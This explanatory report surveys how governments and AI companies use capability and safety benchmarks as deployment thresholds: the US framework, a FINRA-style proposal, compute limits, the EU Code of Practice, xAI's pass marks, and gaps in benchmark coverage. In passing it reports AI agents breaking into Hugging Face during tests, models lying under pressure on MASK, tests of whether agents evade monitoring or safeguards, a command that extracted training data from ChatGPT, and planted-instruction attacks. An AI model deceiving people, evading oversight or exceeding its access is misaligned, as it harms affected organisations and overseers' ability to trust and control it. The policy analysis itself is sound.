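The framework defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk", according to those sources. In September, another Axios *Scoop* (2026) quoted someone who summed up the definition as the government telling companies "you know when you're making a new" frontier model. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* reported that the White House had still not published the framework on 10 September. So although the order calls for a measured threshold, outsiders can't tell whether a score decides which models are covered.

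"State-of-the-art" is also an awkward standard for danger because it compares models only with each other. A model that can break into a typical hospital's network may stop being state-of-the-art when a better model appears, but it can still break in unless the hospital has improved its defences. A threshold for a hazard should depend on what attackers can do to real targets, which may change faster or slower than the ranking of models.

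Excluding open models is harder to defend on safety grounds, since users can remove their protections. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, notes that this leaves out the Chinese open models that worry Washington most. Some companies that publish their models also worry that the exclusion will lead customers to prefer closed products that seem to have government approval.

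A voluntary trigger could become a requirement in practice if large customers or insurers insisted on a government review, because a developer that declined one would lose sales without breaking any law. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, already calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime", as Nolan reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable rules, objects to the secrecy, arguing that a rulebook meant to protect the public doesn't work if only the companies know what is in it. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to conduct the reviews.

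Timing is a separate weakness, because officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during tests of an unreleased model. A review just before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in. The framework's final version also has no process for reporting such incidents to the public, according to Axios.

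In September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, signed a White House accord in which they promised independent audits and internal controls on models' capabilities and alignment. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball found no enforcement mechanism in the accord. On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Auditors may well use benchmarks, but the announced terms do not tie any score to a decision about release.

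### Hassabis's two-stage proposal

Hassabis was chief executive of Google DeepMind when he published his proposal. He stepped down from running Google's AI work in August and now chairs the laboratory, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). His proposal is based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory body that oversees American stockbrokers under federal supervision. An equivalent for AI would get most of its funding from the industry, and its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

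The body would first choose a set of capability benchmarks. A model above certain scores would be "Frontier-class", whether it was open or closed and whichever country it came from. At first, its developer would submit it voluntarily for review up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had proved "effective and robust", such models would have to pass it before anyone could deploy them in the United States. Models below those scores would be exempt throughout.

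The assessment would cover more than the NSA's benchmark. Hassabis lists cybersecurity, biological threats and "other high-risk domains", along with tests of whether agents deceive people or try to get around their safeguards. The body would update the tests perhaps every quarter. It would eventually write its own and keep them secret from developers, so that nobody could tune a model to the questions.

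Hassabis is less clear about what a model would have to do to pass. Under this plan, models are assessed because they are very capable. If passing required a low score on hacking or virology, many frontier models would fail because of the abilities that made them frontier models, including some that defenders and medical researchers want. The pass mark would more plausibly apply to safeguards and behaviour, but Hassabis gives no scores for either and does not explain how the body would combine them.

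The proposal also leaves open who would decide when the assessment is good enough to be mandatory. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary system but called for "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one. Without such a roadmap, a company that dislikes the gate can keep arguing that the tests aren't ready, often with good reason, because the tests are so partial.

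FINRA's record gives some reason to worry about an industry-funded regulator. Kahn cites a study by the consultancy SLCG of FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". FINRA labelled none in the first year, while SLCG found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. A published pass mark would make such leniency harder, but the proposed body would also choose the benchmarks and could retire an inconvenient one at the next quarterly update.

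Hassabis expects designation as a frontier laboratory to carry prestige. If he is right, developers would want high scores on the benchmarks that bring them under the rule, which would offset the temptation to test dangerous capabilities half-heartedly. This seems plausible for general measures of ability, where companies already advertise their results, but less so for a test of how much a model can help with biological weapons.

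The industry has taken up part of Hassabis's plan. OpenAI announced in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, citing a report in The Information, reported that its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The body would be independent of government and turn the companies' safety promises into specific, testable standards. The three companies were still discussing whether it would test models itself or only write the standards. In either form it would lack the power to keep a model off the market, which Hassabis's plan includes and which would make passing the assessment a condition of release.

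### Why regulators look beyond training compute

The simplest threshold is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets it at 10^26, including operations used in later fine-tuning. Developers of models above this threshold must meet transparency and incident-reporting requirements. The largest developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

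Compute is useful as a trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because the figure does not depend on how hard anyone tries to draw out a model's abilities. However, compute does not measure hazard, and its relation to capability changes as training methods improve.

A fixed compute threshold can quickly go out of date, as Anthropic's models show. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these models still advanced the frontier. California's law does not count a model below that threshold as a frontier model, although its developer still has duties if it has trained another model above it.

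Lowering the compute threshold would help for a while. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, which is below even the EU's threshold of 10^25. To keep covering models with the same capability, a legislature would have to lower the threshold nearly every year, and each reduction would bring in more harmless models from smaller developers.

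In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). He proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The figures for OpenAI's models appear in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

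| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have covered GPT-4.5 but not o3, the more capable model. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but are 15.5 points apart on the index. Three successive Claude Sonnet models also had nearly identical loss, while their index scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

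According to IT之家, Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including capability benchmarks run after training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and checks by outside auditors working inside the company. This would fix the error in the table, but a general capability index still can't show which of two equally capable models knows more about pathogens.

### A limit on every score

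A rule based on several capability tests has to combine their results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has a sample framework in which a model must stay below every listed score. In symbols, a model with scores s₁ to sₖ clears the rule only if

s₁ < t₁, s₂ < t₂, … and sₖ < tₖ

where each t is the limit for one test. Suppose a model scores 90 on a virology test and 10 on each of four other tests. Its average is 26, which looks reassuring. If every limit is 50, the rule catches the model because of the virology score alone. This is the opposite of the pooled average in China's content test.

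If exceeding any one limit is enough to flag a model, false alarms become more common as tests are added. If each of ten tests had a 5 percent chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model, and the errors were independent, about 40 percent of harmless models would be flagged at least once. Real capability scores tend to rise and fall together, so the actual rate would probably be lower. Even a 40 percent rate might be tolerable if exceeding a limit only triggered further review, but not if it blocked deployment.

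The every-score rule does not cover hazards missing from the list. A developer that wants low scores must also be required to show that it tried to get high ones.

### The EU's trigger and its company-written gates

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

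The European Commission can also designate a model below that figure, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, results on benchmarks and evaluations, autonomy and number of users. The annex sets no passing score for any benchmark, so a score is only one piece of evidence, although the Commission can add benchmarks and change the thresholds later.

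These two routes form a dual trigger, because either compute or capability is enough for the rule to apply. Each route can cover models that the other misses. Officials can designate a strong model for its capabilities even if it was trained with too little compute to reach the threshold. A model trained with enormous compute is covered even if it did badly on its tests, perhaps because the tests were poor. A rule requiring both conditions would cover neither model. The weakness of the European version is that only the compute route works automatically. The capability route depends on somebody noticing the model and collecting the evidence, which is harder when the developer has not yet had to report anything.

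Once a model is over the trigger, its provider must assess and reduce the systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to do this. It names four risks that every signatory must examine:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

For each of these, the company must define measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do. It can also use other measures, such as the model's tendencies or estimates of harm. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company then writes criteria for using the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and it must allow a safety margin. If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk.

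The Code makes deployment depend on a threshold, but each company sets its own, so two signatories with equally dangerous models could reach opposite decisions and both follow the Code. This makes sense while nobody knows the right score, because a company can adapt its tiers to its test results. It also gives a company an incentive to set the unacceptable tier just above the level it expects its next model to reach. The main check is the EU's AI Office, which receives the companies' frameworks and reports and can question them.

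The Code also has a version of the every-score rule. A company can do less testing, and skip outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already judged safe. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one, within a negligible margin of error, on all the relevant lightweight benchmarks. Benchmarks are better suited to this comparison than to showing absolute safety, because the company has wider evidence about the older model. The comparison is misleading if the new model is more dangerous in a way the benchmarks don't measure.

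The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's power to enforce them took effect only on 2 August 2026, according to Enterprise DNA, a data-training company. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Signing the Code is optional, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

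### xAI's published pass marks

Companies' own capability thresholds are usually triggers rather than limits on release. OpenAI, for example, released Astra even though, according to Axios, it was the first model to reach the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk.

Elon Musk's company xAI used a method closer to the Chinese one. Its risk management framework of August 2025 set two numerical conditions for deployment. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons, and give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure.

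The first number matches the 95 percent refusal rate in China's standard, but xAI applied it to much graver requests. An average of 1 in 20 is little protection against a persistent user. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, the user would more likely than not succeed within 14 attempts. Attempts aren't really independent, and some requests may never work in any wording, but nobody can tell which ones from the average.

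MASK measures how often a model lies under pressure, which is a narrower property than trustworthiness. Evaluators first ask the model a question neutrally to find out what it believes. They then put it in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, such as speaking for a company with something to hide, and record whether its statement contradicts that belief. A model could lie in 49 percent of these cases and still meet xAI's condition.

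Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued in a 2025 post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, that the threshold's exact value was irrelevant because MASK was a poor test for loss of control. In his view, lying under instructions of this kind has little to do with whether a model would act against its developers. He also doubted that any benchmark run before release could settle that question. He seems right that passing MASK is not sufficient evidence that a model is safe from loss of control. But a model that lies readily is poorly suited to autonomous work, so a limit on lying could still be a reasonable necessary condition for deployment, though a limit of half is too high.

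xAI did not treat the threshold even as a necessary condition for release. Later that month it released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software, whose dishonesty rate on MASK was about 72 percent. Any exception for coding tools should be written before the test, even if lies told in the role of a spokesman arguably matter less in a coding tool than in a general assistant. A coding agent that misreports whether its program works can also do plenty of damage.

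By June 2026 xAI's framework had moved to an overall judgement of risk. One advantage is that an assessor can consider what a model is for, how people will get access to it and what went wrong in earlier releases, which a MASK score doesn't measure. The change also suits a company that might miss its own targets. California's law now requires the largest frontier developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a precise promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. Whatever xAI's reasons, the change makes compliance harder for outsiders to check. They needed only one published figure to see that Grok Code Fast 1 had missed the limit, but they would need most of the evidence behind an overall judgement to show that it was wrong.

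## Hazards and failures that the benchmarks miss

A model can meet China's pass marks or xAI's two limits and still be dangerous, for any of four reasons:

1. The hazard has no test. None of the Chinese tests covers loss of control, for example.
2. The test samples only part of the hazard. A privacy test in a chat window doesn't show what the model would do with access to a database.
3. The score does not track real harm. It may mostly reflect how much the model knows.
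4. Models have outgrown the test, so nearly all of them get the same score.

A benchmark's coverage is incomplete if it leaves out some hazards or only partially samples others. Even for the hazards it does cover, a score is misleading if it does not track harm or no longer varies between models.

### Hazards with no test

Very few of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed look for anything new.

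| What the benchmark looks for | Number of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Risks that its designers had defined in advance | 170 |
| New forms of risks that its designers expected | 33 |
| Failures that other research fields know well but safety tests usually ignore | 5 |
| Failures that nobody had foreseen | 2 |

Yu and colleagues found the benchmarks by searching the main machine-learning, language-processing and AI-ethics conferences and a preprint library for papers whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and a term such as "safety", "bias" or "privacy". They discarded papers that did not introduce a safety benchmark. After a trial round on ten items, they divided the rest among themselves, and a second author checked each one. New batches stopped revealing new kinds of weakness after about 160 benchmarks, but the team continued to 210 to make sure. This is a good way to find the kinds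 of weakness that exist, but the sample is not random, so the counts describe these 210 benchmarks more reliably than they describe the whole field.

Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks come with an explicit description of what they miss. One remedy is to take the list of hazards from existing rules. AIR 2024 drew its categories from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies, then checked three earlier benchmarks against them. The best of the three covered 71 percent of the categories. This figure measures only coverage of that list. Nobody can calculate what share of all hazards a benchmark covers, because nobody has a complete list of them.

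*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reaches similar conclusions from about 110 publications that criticise benchmarks. It sorts the complaints into nine groups: poor documentation of the data, tests that don't measure what they claim to, neglect of social context, narrow scope, commercial pressure, gaming, weak vetting by other researchers, saturation, and risks that nobody can foresee. According to the review, most tests use text, usually in English, and almost none measure corrigibility, meaning whether a system accepts correction. It also describes how researchers in 2023 used a simple command to make ChatGPT output several megabytes of sensitive training data, a weakness that safety tests had not revealed. Because Eriksson and colleagues deliberately collected critical papers, their review cannot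 show how often benchmarks fail in these ways.

Self-driving cars clearly show how a good headline measure can miss a hazard. In November 2026 Fortune reported, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, that Waymo's cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. The analysis is Waymo's own, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap over that distance. On 11 November California nevertheless barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

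Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they could not have changed its injury-crash figure. That figure is probably still the better guide to how dangerous the cars are overall, and human drivers enter closures too. But a count of injury crashes would reflect this hazard only after a car had hurt someone.

### Tests that sample part of a hazard

Of the 210 benchmarks, 143 test the model only on isolated exchanges of one request and one answer. Someone who wants help with a harmful project can instead ask for one innocent-looking piece at a time over many exchanges. Yu and colleagues also found that 186 of the benchmarks use a fixed set of test data, so they can't account for users or attackers who change their approach.

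The sample can shrink further when developers run only part of a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes a score on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model solves practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. Beam's score covers only the 107 of the test's 279 questions that don't need images. Even the full test excludes explicitly hazardous material. The report warns against treating the result as a score on the complete test, but a regulator who wrote "virology score" into a rule without specifying the questions could end up comparing models tested on different sets of questions.

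McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, turned problems like this into a scoring system for benchmarks, which they call BenchRisk. They read the public documentation of 26 popular benchmarks and listed 57 ways in which a benchmark could mislead someone who relies on it for a decision. They also listed 196 precautions. Each failure mode has a severity between 0 and 1 and a likelihood that starts at 1, the worst case. A precaution lowers one or both, and the benchmark earns the reduction in risk as points:

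points = (severity × likelihood before precautions) − (severity × likelihood after)

For instance, the failure mode in which developers can run the benchmark as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, restricts these runs, which lowers the likelihood from 1 to 0.3 and the risk from 0.8 to 0.24, so it scores 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, doesn't restrict them and scores zero. China's content test would also score zero, since companies run it themselves and can repeat it freely.

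McGregor and colleagues add up the points within each of five dimensions and convert each total to a scale from 0 to 100. On comprehensiveness, no benchmark scored above 59, and AIR 2024 scored 43 despite the many regulations and policies it draws on. Sixteen of the 26 benchmarks had no precaution against defining the task too broadly to cover it properly. Benchmark developers can fix this with little work by making narrower claims. A few thousand questions can support the claim that a model refuses certain kinds of request in English, but not the claim that it is safe.

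BenchRisk's scores rest on expert judgement. When five BenchRisk authors separately assessed one benchmark, they all agreed on only 117 of the 196 precautions. At least one BenchRisk author had also worked on AILuminate, the benchmark that scored highest. BenchRisk is itself a partial benchmark, because a score of 100 would mean only that a benchmark had dealt with every failure mode on BenchRisk's list.

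### Scores that do not track harm

Eriksson and colleagues describe a program that identified collapsed lungs in X-ray images with high accuracy. It had actually learned to recognise chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20 percent.

With safety benchmarks, the thing that the score really follows is often general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested for this. They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and put the tests on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the one weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most:

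capability of a model = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

where each z is the model's standardised score on one test and each w is that test's weight. This single number captured about 71 percent of the variation between the models. Finally, they compared the ranking it gave with the ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings match, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

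| Safety benchmark | What a high score should indicate | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |

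For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. By this measure, ETHICS and TruthfulQA were hard to distinguish from capability tests. A company could have raised these scores by training a bigger model and advertised the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

A safety score that correlates strongly with capability can still be accurate. A more capable model may repeat fewer misconceptions, which benefits its users. But the same model may also have become better at things the benchmark doesn't measure, such as helping with a cyberattack, and a deployment rule based on the score could miss this. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also correlate weakly with capability.

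How strongly a safety benchmark's scores correlate with accuracy can depend on the scoring rule. Ren and colleagues measured calibration, which is whether, for example, the answers a model gives with 70 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time. One common measure of calibration had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, and another had a correlation of 0.20.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in tests for agents. In one of these tests, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents have done and judges whether each record is unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but the share of harmless records that the model correctly called harmless had a correlation of only 0.16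 with MMLU, although it came from the same answers.

F1 also rewards a model that exercises no judgement. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that calls every record unsafe gets

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the cases are unsafe, so a model that labelled every case unsafe would get an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 real models with usable results scored lower, although all five could tell safe cases from unsafe ones to some degree.

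Wang and colleagues then compared the rankings that three agent-safety benchmarks gave to 18 models released in 2024 and 2025. Four of the models show how far apart the results can be (1 is safest):

| Model | AgentHarm: leaves harmful tasks undone | InjecAgent: ignores planted instructions | R-Judge: recognises harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| o3-mini | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
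| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

A gate at 0.7 on AgentHarm alone would admit Llama-3.1-8B and exclude GPT-4.1-nano. The same gate on InjecAgent would do the opposite. Both results can be valid because the benchmarks measure different behaviour. However, AgentHarm deducts points according to how much of a harmful task the model completes, so a model that attempts the task but fails looks safe. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model, so this may explain part of its high score.

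Small samples can also produce misleading correlations between benchmarks. Wang and colleagues saw a strong trade-off between AgentHarm and R-Judge with seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but it vanished with 18 models (0.02). They ran each model only once per benchmark, so some of the differences between individual models may also be due to chance.

Yu and colleagues' figures for Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, show how much the frequency of harmful requests matters. The model refused 81 percent of test requests for sexual content and 85 percent of those involving violence or extremism. In a large collection of real conversations, about 5.9 percent of requests were for sexual content and 0.8 percent involved violence or extremism. If each failure rate is multiplied by the frequency of that kind of request, failures involving sexual content make up 1.15 percent of all requests,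 and those involving violence or extremism make up 0.12 percent. That is almost a tenfold difference, even though the refusal rates are similar. The people in that collection may not be typical users, but a modest bias would not explain so large a gap.

Severity can matter even more. In another example, Yu and colleagues estimate a platform's yearly liability for copyright violations, assuming 1,000 daily users and a model that fails about 1 percent of the relevant tests. With a typical court award of about $32,000, they estimate a liability of roughly $10,000 a year. Awards in past cases ranged mostly from $345 to $2.9 million, so the same failure rate could lead to a yearly liability anywhere from about $100 to about $1 million.

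### A biology score and a laboratory trial

Llama and Qwen were less safe with tools than their refusal scores indicated. A score can also make a model look more dangerous than it is.

By 2025, AI was already better than experts at answering questions about laboratory problems. The Virology Capabilities Test launched with 322 questions, which 57 expert virologists helped write, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Virologists with internet access answered 22.1 percent of questions correctly in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. o3 beat 94 percent of the experts on questions matched to their fields.

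*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether this ability would let a beginner do the work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 used the internet without AI, and the other 77 used the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, with the safety filters off. The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

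| Measure | Comparison group | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on the virology test | 22.1% (expert virologists) | 43.8% (o3 alone) |
| Novices who completed the three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% (internet only) | 5.2% |
| Novices who completed the cell-culture task | 55.3% (internet only) | 68.8% |

Four people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five without it. This result does not support a rule that treats expert-level answers from a model as proof that a novice can now do the work. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. The work also takes some manual and visual skill, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

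The models may still have helped participants in the trial. The AI group got further in 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

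A regulator who treated the trial as an all-clear could make the opposite mistake. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, which a determined person could easily exceed. The results appeared in February 2026, almost six months after the last session, and models have improved a great deal since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate. But the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which are hard parts of any real attempt, so the danger could be smaller than the task results suggest.

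The virology score was a good reason to run the trial, and it would still be a good reason to repeat the trial with current models. It is much less useful for estimating how many people could cause harm.

### Tests that models outgrow

Benchmarks score worst in BenchRisk on longevity, meaning how long they stay informative after release. Twenty-four of the 26 benchmarks scored 28 or less out of 100, and six scored zero. The main reason is that researchers publish their questions so that others can check the work, and the questions then end up in training data even if nobody games the test. The two exceptions, AILuminate (75) and a private version of the reasoning test ARC-AGI (52), keep material secret. McGregor and colleagues accept that secrecy makes a benchmark less useful to science, and don't recommend it for benchmarks that serve only research.

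Keeping a test secret doesn't stop models from becoming good enough to pass it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model tries to carry out an attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model completed an average of 16 steps.

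AISI spent five months building a harder cyber range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December, AISI reported that two had. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

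A setup error made the test easier by giving the models more initial network access than AISI had intended, and so did the absence of active defenders. The tested versions also lacked the safeguards that OpenAI gives the public ones. However, AISI believes the models can probably do more than the test revealed. Engadget reports that, in response to the findings, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

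Once every leading model completes a range, success on it no longer distinguishes between them. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same perfect record, yet a typical successful run cost $429 with the first and $168 with the second. That difference matters to an attacker on a budget, but it doesn't appear in a pass-or-fail score. A trigger based on the range would still correctly catch both models, but a regulator couldn't use it to determine which one needed stronger protections, or how much stronger the next model was. The problem is worse with a safeguard test, because a test that every model passes doesn't block any of them.

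Scores can also bunch together well below the maximum. On a test of laboratory work with human pathogens, Beam had the highest score, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* puts the five leading models within one percentage point of each other. A threshold in the middle of that group would separate models that are practically the same.

Regulators may not have time to replace tests. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that leading models could complete with 80 percent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Its estimate three months earlier was 8 months. At the faster rate, that length would slightly more than double in the five months it took to build Zero Energy. A regulator would therefore have to design a new test well beyond what current models can do, and nobody yet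 knows whether the scoring works at that level.

### Residual risk as a sum

The effect of all four gaps is easiest to see by returning to the formula for expected harm, N × P × h (yearly attempts, chance of success and average harm). The same formula can describe accidents if N counts the occasions on which one could happen. Residual risk is then the sum over every route to harm, some of which the tests examine and some of which they don't:

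residual risk = Σ NᵢPᵢhᵢ (tested routes) + Σ NⱼPⱼhⱼ (untested routes)

If a model passes and the result shows that Pᵢ is at most uᵢ on each tested route, then the first part of the sum is at most Σ Nᵢuᵢhᵢ. The tests set no limit on the second part, because they produced no information about any Pⱼ. The second part includes every hazard without a test and the untested routes within tested hazards.

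The limit on the first part holds only if the model behaves in use as it did in the test and the score tracks real success. It also requires outside estimates of N and h. The limit weakens when models outgrow the test. When every model completes a cyber range, P on that route could be as high as 1, so the test no longer limits it.

Measuring only the harm from tested routes can be misleading. If, hypothetically, tested routes account for 10 units of expected harm a year and untested routes for 40, a developer who halves the harm on tested routes can truthfully report a 50 percent improvement, even though total expected harm falls by only 10 percent, from 50 units to 45.

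A good score on one agent-safety benchmark is weak evidence about performance on another, and presumably weaker still about a hazard that nobody has thought to test. Wang and colleagues found that the typical correlation between different agent-safety benchmarks was only 0.22. They found some evidence of a stronger link between closely related hazards. AgentHarm had a correlation of 0.72 with a separate test of harmful requests in disguised form, even after they adjusted for general knowledge, though the plausible range ran from 0.17 to 0.97. Eriksson and colleagues also cite work in which further training to fix one safety problem made models worse in other areas of safety.

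Restricting where a system operates can limit the second part, as testing can. California kept Waymo's cars off freeways but let them keep running on city streets. This reduced N on that route to zero, so the state did not need to measure how often the cars would enter a closed freeway.

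## Why a threshold can shift effort away from unmeasured hazards

A partial benchmark would miss some hazards even if developers ignored it. When permission to deploy depends on the score, developers also have a reason to move money and staff from those hazards to the ones it measures. This can make a system more dangerous overall even if nobody cheats. For example, a company that moves its biosecurity team onto a cyber test may produce a model that is less useful to hackers but more useful to someone growing a virus.

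### The multitask model

Economists developed this argument about employees. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to teach the basic skills that appear on standardised tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

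The model has an employer and a worker with several tasks, and makes four main assumptions:

- The worker decides how to divide effort among the tasks, and effort spent on one makes effort on the others more costly.
- The employer values all the tasks but can measure results on only some of them, often imprecisely.
- Pay consists of a fixed wage plus a bonus in proportion to the measured results.
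- The worker will do a certain amount of work without any bonus.

The last assumption explains why weak incentives can beat strong ones. A worker on a fixed wage gains nothing by favouring one task, so the employer can say how to divide the time. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a contractor renovating a house. The owner can tell whether the work finishes on time but can't measure care or helpful advice, and a job done without any care is worth nothing. Any bonus for speed, however small, leads the contractor to put all their effort into it. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk.

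That result is extreme because effort moves freely between the two tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula. If the employer can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all, and the worker does some of both, the best bonus is

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ and C₂₂ describe the worker's costs, and the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much effort the worker takes from the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one. Suppose a unit of effort on either task is worth 10, and each unit added to the measured task takes half a unit from the other. The best bonus is then 5. If a unit of effort on the unmeasured task is worth 30, the best bonus is −5, so the employer should penalise good results on the measured task even though it is useful. If each unit added to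 the measured task instead adds half a unit to the other, and both are again worth 10, the best bonus is 15.

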